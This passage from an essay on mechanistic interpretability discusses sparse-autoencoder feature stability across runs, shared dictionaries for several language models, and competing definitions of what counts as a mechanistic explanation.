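This can happen because the autoencoder is trained to keep few features active. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its features are combinations of the smaller dictionary's features rather than anything more basic.

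To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had found. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using the one that best suits the task. The list of kinds then depends partly on what the researcher wants to do, unlike the list of chemical elements.

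### Unstable features in stable planes

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

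Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features were more likely to respond to superficial details. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

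But the unstable features were not just noise, because the unstable directions from different runs filled much the same region of the space, even though a particular direction rarely came back. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided up the plane in different ways.

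They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Nearly all the stability disappeared, but automatic methods still produced descriptions of the features that scored well. This is good evidence that labels alone are a poor guide to what a model has learned, and that reappearance is a useful additional test. But reappearance isn't a causal test, because a feature could come back in every run without affecting the model's output.

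### One dictionary for several models

Two recent projects try to make models share features from the start, instead of matching them afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single autoencoder that serves four models, with 32 of its 32,768 features active at a time. When two models read the same text, the overlap between their sets of active features was about 0.6, which means they shared roughly 24 of their 32 features. The overlap was about as large for a fifth model that wasn't used to train the autoencoder.

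In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) took four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters, and gave each model its own encoder and decoder around a common dictionary. The shared dictionary accounted for 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' activity on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for autoencoders trained on each model separately, so it kept 96.6 per cent of their performance.

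Many descriptions also carried over from one model to another, but this result covers only features with a clear description in at least one model. These were 17.2 per cent of the features tested when each feature had a single label for all four models. To test whether a feature plays the same role in different models, Ognev and colleagues then scored how well each feature matched the model's input and how it affected the output, and compared the scores across pairs of models. The correlations averaged 0.52 and 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They call this partial alignment and say it does not establish that the features have equivalent causal effects, so two models may respond to the same texts with "the same" feature but use it differently.

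Training also rewarded agreement between the models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a further test, in which they left out each of the four models in turn, froze the dictionary, and then fitted the omitted model to it. On average, the omitted model's reconstruction was 97.9 per cent as good as that of its own dedicated autoencoder. This is better evidence, although the omitted model was restricted to features learned from the others for about half of its training. These results show that several models can use a common set of features, but not that studying each model separately would produce the same set. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that it would not.

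### What counts as mechanistic

Researchers who study heads and features call their field mechanistic interpretability, but they do not agree on what the term means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. In the narrow technical sense, the term covers only research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns inputs into outputs. In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a network's internals. People also use it for the work of a particular community, and for interpretability research in general.

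The narrow sense of "mechanistic" excludes non-causal methods, such as describing the structure of a model's representations or correlating features with inputs. By this standard, ablating induction heads is mechanistic, but reading the texts that activate a feature is not. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention an even stricter sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads do not meet it because they are only one step in producing a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that current research in the field rarely mentions causality.

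Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a definition that researchers can apply. They say that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be

- model-level, so it is about the network and not the larger software system around it,
- ontic, so it refers to real entities in the network,
- causal-mechanistic, so it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect, and
- falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

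Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with those that cite a correlation, a purpose or a general law. The second requirement is hard for features to meet. An unstable feature seems to depend more on the autoencoder's random seed than on the model, although the region it lies in is more likely to correspond to something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions.

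### Should the field admit non-causal explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition describes one kind of research, and they do not mean to imply that other kinds are useless. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they count an appeal to general laws as a virtue in an explanation. They find that current methods neglect this virtue and encourage researchers to look for universal principles about neural networks. Valuing general laws is compatible with their definition if the laws only supplement a causal account.

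We can make a stronger case with a theorem that Yang and Hu proved for another purpose. It explains why no stable scaling in their family gives a third class of very wide network, without tracing a causal chain through any one network. Leaving the theorem out of "mechanistic interpretability" does no harm if the term only names a field, but if its definition were a standard for all explanations of networks, it would exclude a good one.

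Gerasimov and colleagues' planes are an example from within language models. More training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent. If these features do lie in low-dimensional regions, which Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not proved for every case, part of the explanation is geometrical. We can reach any point in a plane by combining two directions in it, and many pairs of directions will do. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct the model's activity well therefore does little to favour one pair over another, however much data is used. Like Euler's theorem, this geometrical fact limits what any causal process could achieve and does not describe a step in one.

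A defender of causal explanation can reply that the number of dimensions passes Woodward's test. In the artificial data, features outside the plane were stable and features inside it were not, so one could presumably stabilise a feature by moving it out of the plane. That seems right, but moving the feature would not change the geometry of the plane.

The geometry does not make instability inevitable, either. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of capping the number of active features, had only 0.3 per cent unstable features at a similar level of sparsity. It also reconstructed the model's activity less well, accounting for 83.3 per cent of the variation instead of 89.2. So the geometry can explain why good reconstruction alone does not determine which features an autoencoder finds, but to explain why a particular autoencoder found its features, we need causes such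 as the penalty and the seed.
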